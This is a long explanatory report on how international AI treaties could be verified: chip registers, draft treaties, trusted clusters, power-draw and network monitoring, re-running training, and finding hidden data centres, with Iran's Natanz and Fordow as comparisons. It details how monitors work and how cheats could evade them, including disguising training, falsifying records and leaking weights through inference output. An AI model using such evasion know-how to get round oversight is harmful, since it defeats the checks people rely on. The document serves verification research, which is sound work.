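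Data centres are large buildings with conspicuous power supplies, so satellites and electricity records can help inspectors find them. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a cluster of 30,000 chips draws about 42 megawatts. But its owner could spread the chips over six sites that draw 7 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to do this, because developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. They think inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Inspectors also cannot tell from a power meter whether a site is running AI or other computing.

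Most proposals settle on counting chips, partly because a frontier model needs thousands of them and splitting a project between buildings does not reduce that number. Each chip is also a separate object that somebody has bought and installed. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025), so inspectors could begin counting at a handful of factories.

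A count of chips alone does not show what they are computing. The count also depends on a definition of which processors are AI chips, as American export controls do now. A state could try to build a cluster from processors just outside that definition, though it would need more of them.

### A register from factory to scrapyard

A chip register would start at the factory. Inspectors there would count the working chips, and the manufacturer would give each one an identity, ideally a secret cryptographic key that never leaves the chip. The register would then record each chip's transfer to the company that builds it into a server, to the buyer and to the data centre, along with every later sale or move. At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left between visits. When a chip failed or its owner replaced it, inspectors would watch it being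 destroyed.

The best chances to cheat come at the beginning and end of this chain. Factories always discard some defective chips, so a plant that gets 51 good chips from each silicon wafer can report 50 and divert 2% of its output before the chips are registered. An owner can also report working chips as scrap. If owners report scrapping 2 million chips in a year and a tenth of those reports are false, 200,000 working chips drop out of the register.

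Ordinary labels are a weak defence against smuggling. Serial numbers alone have not stopped smugglers from passing inspections, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Electronic location checks would make it harder to pass off one chip as another. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two neighbouring buildings. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

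Location checks can be defeated by anyone who extracts the key from the chip and puts it in another machine, which then answers from the approved place while the chip works elsewhere. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that these checks would require new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones, and probably better protection against tampering. Inspectors could count chips by hand and install cameras without any new technology, as soon as governments let them in.

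Some people object to any register because they fear what governments would do with it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to critics who compared such rules to a "global panopticon". The objection is weak if the register covers only large holdings of specialised chips, which few individuals own, but it becomes stronger if the register also has to cover small clusters and consumer hardware.

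### What a 1% error would hide

The size of the error that a register can tolerate depends on how many chips a forbidden project needs. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 manages in training:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

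Suppose the world has 20 million such chips and the register is 99% complete. The missing 1% is 200,000 chips, which could finish the same run in about two weeks. A lower cap makes the problem worse, because a forbidden run then needs fewer chips.

| Cap on training | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Share of 20 million chips | Time with 200,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 0.14% | 14 days |
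| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.014% | 35 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.0014% | 3.5 hours |

The last column is theoretical, since nobody could use 200,000 chips efficiently for so short a run. The table still shows that a low cap leaves a wider margin of safety but requires a far more accurate register.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% of that plutonium is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

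The two errors have different causes, however. An error at a plutonium plant may come only from imprecise measurement. Inspectors can count chips exactly, so a chip register is wrong mainly because some chips were never entered. Hidden chips can also be reused, so the missing 200,000 could do 25 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in a year, although they would lose value as better chips appeared.

If the first inventory relied on sellers' records, it would probably miss much more than 1% of the chips in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, a unit that lets analysts add up different chips.) The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China and enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in four or five days.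 Smugglers hid these chips from American officials, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are. It could find and declare them if it joined an agreement in good faith, or keep them hidden if it wanted to cheat, since no legal sales records lead to them.

### A draft treaty with a low ceiling

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low by current standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model with public weights, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would ban training it again from scratch. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a ceiling set too high much worse than one set too low.

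The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit on chips supports the limit on training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters could reach it in 18 days if their owner could link them efficiently.

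Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tips from insiders and short-notice inspections. Owners would move the chips to declared sites. Factories would report new production so that no chips were diverted on the way to those sites. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, and their basic task would be to tell whether a cluster was running an existing model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this work.

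The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They accept that the United States would lose its lead, that people would go without useful AI, and that secrets could leak to inspectors. They believe the draft would be technically sufficient if it came into force today, but they admit that the political will is lacking and that progress in AI could make the draft less effective.

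The chip register alone cannot verify this agreement. A cheat could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by running only 290 chips for 100 days. That is about one in 69,000 of a stock of 20 million, and no plausible inventory is complete enough to rule out a gap that small. The draft therefore relies much more on informers, intelligence and restrictions on research than a treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would.

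### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI, recommends a different bargain called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario's six authors say it is a recommendation, not their best guess about the future. They put the chance of it happening at 3–15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed account of the scenario and its supplements.

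The checks in the first year are crude. Large owners of data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publish their main purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings first. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its holdings.

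In the story, investigators cannot trace about 1% of the compute sold, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers and because some chips have gone out of service. Satellite images later reveal half of it in data centres. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, a slightly lower share. They would then move these to licensed data centres, which he calls "whitesites", where each side could audit the other. Inspectors at the factories would make sure new chips went there too.

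These percentages are the planners' estimates, and nobody has tried such a search. Even if they are right, the untraced chips would still provide a lot of compute. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the total is 280 million. The 0.5% left untraced would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days.

Whether this is alarming depends on what makes a secret project dangerous. If a fixed amount of compute is enough to build a dangerous model, 1.4 million chips are plenty. Plan A relies on the view that the danger lies in overtaking everyone else, in which case a project with half a percent of the world's compute is at a severe disadvantage. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

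Plan A includes two pauses. During the first, in 2029, all new training stops while companies continue to run existing models. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to check for training. Research resumes in 2030 under common rules, and developers build more capable models step by step. The second pause lasts from 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, until 2040. Developers use those five years to learn how to make more powerful systems safe.

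The plan first verifies that chips are running only approved models and leaves verifying training for later. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that a permitted training run stays below a FLOP limit is probably harder than checking that no training happens. She still warns against relying only on the easier check, because an agreement that permits some training needs the harder one. Neither set of tools was ready in early December 2026. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026).

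### Why a fixed threshold ages

A significant quantity of plutonium will still be 8 kg in ten years, but a fixed FLOP threshold permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. The parties could lower the threshold to compensate, but only for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is a cautious estimate, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² after a little over four years. A cluster of 16 chips, which the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, can perform 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Inspectors would then have to look for equipment that many university departments own. Alexander thinks agreements between states that don't trust each other become impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines.

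Until then, much depends on who can change the threshold and what happens if they disagree. Scher and colleagues let the council revise the thresholds and keep it small so that it can act quickly. But if any change needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, either can block it, and a fixed threshold becomes more permissive as training methods improve. A treaty could instead cut the cap every year unless both sides agreed to leave it alone. The size of the cut would still be a guess, since published estimates of progress differ widely. To improve the guess, the parties could train a model just below the cap each year at a jointly audited site, using the best methods they know, and test what it can do.

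Plan A avoids some of this trouble by capping capability. The two countries raise the cap together, at the same rate, so they don't have to predict how capable a model trained with a given number of FLOP will be. But they need reliable tests, so they again have to ensure that each developer has handed over its best model and that the model performs as well as it can on them.

### Limits on research

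Slowing research would keep every threshold from going out of date so quickly. It is also the hardest limit to verify, because an idea has no weight, uses no power and does not pass through a factory. A developer with a much better training method may need fewer of the chips that inspectors are counting, whereas a better way to enrich uranium still requires tonnes of uranium.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include better ways of training one model on many scattered chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and insiders could report violations. These methods can expose a programme with hundreds of staff, but are much less likely to expose three people who share an idea and test it in runs below 10²² FLOP, which the draft agreement permits without monitoring.

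Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes almost all research public. Rival companies and outside auditors can then see how developers train each frontier model and raise the alarm if something looks dangerous. Developers also rely mainly on adding compute for progress and avoid algorithmic breakthroughs, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it. The drawback is that a secret project can use the published methods too.

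A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this does not address the main danger. If researchers can communicate freely, someone may publish a method so efficient that it makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and no limit on large data centres would then help. The commenter wanted the United States and China to keep advanced research secret from the public while placing researchers in each other's laboratories, and pointed out that the United States has restricted publications on military radar since the Second World War. Another commenter replied that both governments, which are the two most able to build a hidden project, would then know the efficient method, and each could run it without the other noticing.

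Much of this dispute depends on whether such a method exists and whether a small group could find it. A third commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, a limit on chips also slows research, and inspectors don't need to monitor most researchers. Otherwise, even a perfect chip register will eventually fail to limit AI development.

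Inspectors could also measure research by the compute it uses. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every other restriction on research depends on these audited reports. For example, a company that has promised not to use its newest model internally could break the promise on unmonitored chips.

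Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such reports might work. A company would log each job's type, user and chip-hours, then publish the totals. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20% under an agreed slowdown. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat once a company has a reason to, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports spending 20% of its compute on this research could be spending 26%, which is 30% more than it reported.

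Auditors would also have to decide which computing jobs count toward the limit. An experiment that teaches a model to find its own mistakes might make it both safer and more capable, and a company under a limit would have an incentive to log it as safety research. Work that uses very little compute would not appear in the log, although researchers would need chips to test their ideas.

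## How could inspectors check what declared chips are doing without taking secrets?

A register can show that a data centre holds 10,000 AI chips, but those chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors could tell the difference by reading the developer's code, training data and weights, but no developer or government would allow that, because a rival could copy all three. Baker and colleagues consider the register much less sensitive, since a list of sites and chips gives a competitor little direct help.

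Nuclear inspectors have checked secret objects without studying them. Under New START, for example, they counted warheads that were kept covered. But they needed only a count. Chip inspectors would need to know more than the amount of computing, because a permitted job and a forbidden one may be equally large and run on the same chips. A closer parallel is the template method, in which inspectors confirm that an object is a real warhead by comparing a measurement of it with a stored measurement of a known warhead. Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the hard part is showing that the known warhead was genuine. Inspectors who rely on recordings of permitted computing have the same difficulty showing that the recordings are genuine.

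In their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches, which would work alongside whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Security features in the chips could log what the chips do. Devices on the cables could record traffic between chips. Power meters and other sensors could show how much the chips were doing, while inspectors re-ran a sample of the declared work. They outline a plausible answer to every weakness they found, but many of the devices do not exist yet. Until research makes substantial progress, they expect a determined state could get round all three approaches.

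### A computer both sides can trust

Each approach needs somewhere for a program to examine secret material without any foreigner seeing it. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that each side secures against the other. Inspectors can rely on the results because they supply and run the machines, while the developer controls the room and can ensure that only the agreed answer leaves. If that answer is only "pass" or "fail", it is too short to contain the model's weights. The developer would also supervise the operators, check them for storage devices on their way out and block radio signals, perhaps with a metal cage.

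Devices inside the developer's own data centre need similar precautions. Both sides would agree on one simple, public design. The developer would take apart a random sample to look for hidden transmitters, and inspectors would examine others for tampering. Inspectors would read the devices on site under the developer's supervision, as the IAEA does with its cameras.

Re-running a developer's work in a trusted cluster is easiest on the same model of chip that the developer used, but that chip may come from a company that the inspectors distrust. The developer could be asked to convert its program to run on the inspectors' own chips. Inspectors could also imitate the developer's chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would work only for tiny samples.

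| Approach | What it records | Where the analysis happens | Can it use existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A signed log of the code, data and model in each job | On the chip or a trusted cluster | Some have the features, but probably not securely enough |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between servers or chips | On a trusted cluster or secured chips on site | Yes between servers; links between single chips need redesigned hardware |
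| Sensors and a partial re-run | Power use and other readings, plus the developer's saved results | On a trusted cluster | Yes |

### Logs signed by the chip

Many chips already have secure boot, which allows only approved basic software to start. For verification, that software would also keep a log. Before each job, the developer would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would be. The software would check this against what the chip did. It would then issue a certificate, signed with a secret key inside the chip, that a particular model came from particular code and data. The chip would also count its certificates so a developer could not delete one unnoticed.

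Some of this technology already exists. Programmers have released a limited version of the certificates as open-source software. Several chip companies offer or plan Confidential Computing, a feature that lets parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Those partners were cooperating, but a treaty has to work even when one side wants to cheat.

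If the chip is secure, its log is the most precise evidence available, because inspectors do not have to infer from outside what the chip is doing. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips the other designed.

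One proposal puts the log in a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a sealed enclosure that would protect both, and says the processor would erase its secrets if anyone broke in. The processor could count a job's operations and confirm that the chip had not done certain kinds of work. The same survey covers a more ambitious idea, which would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start. No prototype of this exists, and its designers would have to decide what happens when one party does not respond. Baker and colleagues also worry that whoever controls any lock of this kind could shut down a rival's chips.

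### Taps on the cables

Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so a device on the cables can collect evidence without relying on the chips' own reports. The device would have to sample the traffic, because a link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips carry roughly ten times as much, and their designs are often proprietary.

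Inspectors would then compare the samples with the program the developer declared. A match would ideally show that the cluster ran that program and nothing else. Nobody yet knows how to establish this reliably from recorded traffic, and Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. Encryption between chips makes it harder, because the traffic can't be analyzed without the keys.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring at an easier point, the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A gateway there would compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of everything that passes through. Any change to a message changes its fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to a long, unpredictable message. The developer keeps the messages and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints.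 Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the developer must send the matching messages to a trusted cluster and show that its declared model produced the replies.

If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed stays the same whether the data centre sends a million replies or a trillion.

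The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues wanted to avoid one because a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique can adequately confirm a chip's integrity against a highly capable opponent. Instead, passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side receives its own copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

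The team has tried parts of this design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, though other engineers have built comparable traffic filters at that speed. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months. Even a perfect gateway would only make it hard to send the results of hidden work out of the building through the cables. The work could continue inside, and inspectors would still have to make sure nobody carried the results out another way.

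### Following one declared training run

Sensors and re-running suit a data centre where inspectors cannot modify the chips or internal cables. Suppose a developer declares that a site with 10,000 chips spent 100 days on a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and on serving customers. Inspectors use power meters and cameras to confirm that all the chips were running throughout, a total of 24 million chip-hours.

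During the run, the developer saves a snapshot of the weights every hour, with the data and code that produced it, and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each snapshot so that they can detect any later changes. Afterwards, the inspectors choose 60 of the 2,400 hours at random. For each one, the trusted cluster loads the snapshot from the start of the hour, repeats the training and compares its result with the next snapshot. If the records for 5% of the hours were false, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one false record. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would take about three weeks to repeat the 60 hours of training.

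A successful re-run shows that the declared steps produce the declared results. It does not prove that the developer obtained the weights that way, since a forged history might also pass. Choi and colleagues (2023) proposed further checks. The starting weights and the order of the training data should come from random numbers that the developer could not choose, and a genuine snapshot of the model should fit its most recent training data especially well. Researchers have done only limited testing of these checks, and nobody can rule out a new kind of forgery. Checking the order of the data also doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

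Inspectors then have to establish whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time. Baker and colleagues give this formula for one way of doing it:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40%, the training run accounts for 20.8 million chip-hours. If customers' requests account for another 2.4 million, about 0.8 million are unaccounted for. That is only 3% of the total, but enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same gap would hardly matter.

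The answer depends heavily on utilisation, which ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, hardware and software. If the developer really achieved 50%, its run took 16.7 million chip-hours, and it had another 4.2 million to spare, enough for 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can assume a high figure to avoid being fooled. But if they assume 50% and an honest developer achieves only 40%, the developer cannot account for those 4.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer become more efficient, which would mean giving technical assistance to a rival.

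If the re-runs and the accounts match, inspectors know roughly how the developer trained the model and how much computing they may have missed. They also know which weights to test for dangerous abilities, so the developer cannot pass off a weaker model as the one it trained.

### How much a power meter reveals

Every operation uses energy, so a meter might seem to offer a simple count of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it doesn't. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, the chip's voltage and even the values it is multiplying. An honest job could therefore use a range of amounts of energy, and hidden work could fit inside that range:

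largest hidden work = energy the inspectors cannot explain ÷ energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. For Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, the team calculated that hidden work could, in the worst case, reach 1.16 times the machine's entire declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.) A deliberately chosen schedule hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059 times capacity at best. If that ratio held for the invented site, whose chips could theoretically perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about 5 × 10²⁴ operations could still go unnoticed. The calculation assumes a perfect meter and a trustworthy check that the declared work took place.

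Meters are better at identifying the type of work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training can be recognized mainly when the chip updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference.

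The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. They trained the software on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which would hinder the operator even if the software missed the training. Chips also report their own power use, but the operator's software handles those reports and could falsify them. An outside probe avoids this problem, although someone has to install and guard it.

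Kimpson took the opposite approach and trained his software only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. He recorded the electric current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive for one chip and a tiny model of 168 million weights, but they do not carry over easily to a data centre. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that test. Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may be harmless. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards,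 which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

His monitor also has the template problem. Inspectors have to record the permitted work on the developer's own chips, and if forbidden training gets into that recording, the monitor may treat it as normal and not flag it. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training work. They also need recordings from several days, because with only a short recording from one day, the software flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

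A cheaper option is to measure the whole building's power use with one meter. Chips training a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), software that tracks this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. However, the power readings came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger false alarms.

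### When a model doesn't repeat itself

Re-running also has to work for inference, which occupies many of the chips in a commercial data centre. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the same model, question and seed should give the same answer, but often don't because of small effects in the hardware and software. For example, chips may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, which occasionally changes the next token. A dishonest operator could blame a false record on rounding.

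*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would choose with the same seed. If the provider is running the declared model, the tokens differ only occasionally, so a different model can soon be detected. Within 300 tokens, the method detected when a provider had swapped the model for a compressed version with four-bit weights, scoring above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The team has released working software for vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

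Any tolerance for small differences leaves some room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token, even with a check of this kind. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer.

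The statistical method in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) can help inspectors decide when to act. It checks for evidence of a leak after every answer while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long monitoring continues. In tests on four models, it failed to detect some very slow leaks within 250 answers. Such leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model, but they could still carry a small secret.

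Repeating a job exactly would remove most of the uncertainty. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already gives identical results, even with many fast systems, if the hardware, software and group of requests processed together stay the same. In 2026, DeepSeek published software that gives identical results even when that group changes. It was built for a large commercial model, and DeepSeek reported little loss of speed. Developers would still have to record the exact conditions of every job, and inspectors would need the same hardware or a faithful imitation of it.

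Inspectors could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Anyone can check such a proof without trusting the chip's maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts this with re-running snapshots, which takes little computation but gives only statistical confidence. The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs for AI is the amount of computation they require.

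### How long would it take to build?

In a study published at Oxford in July 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed a scheme with two main parts. States would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and create a mutually verified data centre, where both sides could check the machines and run tests on secret material without revealing it.

The study deliberately assumes difficult conditions. Developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of compute much more powerful. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. Even under these conditions, the study estimates that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years, although Harack and colleagues judged such rules unverifiable in 2025. It gave only a "maybe"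 to an international system for detecting emergencies in AI computing, even after five years of serious effort.

Experiments in 2026 support part of this forecast. Probes and re-running software now work on single chips and individual models, and the tests include attempts to deceive them. But the forecast depends on serious effort, so it is a poor guide to what will happen without it. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million for verification and other controls in hardware the following year. Both sums are a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone now spends on compute.

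Making and installing the devices would also take time. The most precise monitoring may need a sensor or tap for every chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then inviting the best available attackers, possibly including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the devices before mass production.

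## How would a hidden data centre or project be found?

Monitoring devices work only in buildings that inspectors know about. A state could follow the rules at its declared data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else, as Iraq enriched uranium in secret before 1991. Whether anyone noticed would depend on what detectable signs the hidden site produced.

An enrichment plant leaves uranium particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. The plant's builders also have to buy unusual goods, such as strong alloys, and satellites can photograph the construction. A data centre leaves no particles, so inspectors who arrive after the chips have been removed cannot learn what was there by wiping surfaces.

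A data centre uses far more power for its size than a modern centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant and half as much as an old diffusion plant. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which has to leave the building. The site also needs power lines and thousands of chips that come from a handful of factories.

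### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began building a large underground enrichment plant near Natanz in 2000 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003) or 2001 (Iran Watch). On 14 August 2002, an exiled opposition group named the site at a press conference in Washington and described the front companies that bought the equipment (*The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, NDU Press, 2012).

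Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that American intelligence found Iran's enrichment site at Natanz before the Iranian exiles who usually get the credit. He cites a trade journal's report from December 2002 that American analysts had suspected the site for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records. They had given the IAEA its coordinates about six months before the report. Lewis also cites a book that says the United States had recruited a member of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network in the 1990s and left him in place to identify customers.

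The exiles thought Natanz would produce nuclear fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, used their rough description of the location to find the site in a commercial image archive, according to its paper *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*. The institute published the images in December 2002 and suggested that the site was a centrifuge plant. Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003 and let inspectors visit that month.

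Iran built its next secret plant, Fordow, at an underground military site near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, after Western intelligence agencies had found it. Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). Inspectors who visited in late October found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed.

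Iran said it started building the Fordow plant in the second half of 2007. Commercial satellite images showed work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and ISIS's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* dates the start of the plant itself to between June 2006 and June 2007. FDD (2019), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, concluded from Iran's own nuclear archive that the official date was false.

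Satellites had photographed the digging at Fordow years before the plant was announced, but tunnels on a military base can have many purposes. Several governments gave the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design, which matched what inspectors later saw. That information probably came from people or documents, because satellites can't photograph the layout of a plant inside a mountain.

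Both plants were exposed within about three years of the start of construction and before they had enriched any uranium. A similar delay would matter much more with AI, because the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A rival might find one only after training had started there. The two cases may also make detection look easier than it is, because nobody can count the sites that stayed secret. Iran had hidden smaller enrichment work from inspectors for more than 15 years before the big construction project at Natanz exposed it.

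### What each method needs from the suspected state

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training. It sorts the methods by the consent each one needs.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs from the suspected state | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Nothing for satellites; permission for flights | Building underground |
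| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Nothing, though contact with staff is easier with consent | Telling fewer people |
| Energy monitoring | Large, steady use of power | Nothing if spies get the data; otherwise records or meters | Placing the site at a power plant |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Nothing if exporting countries share their records | Using chips made at home |
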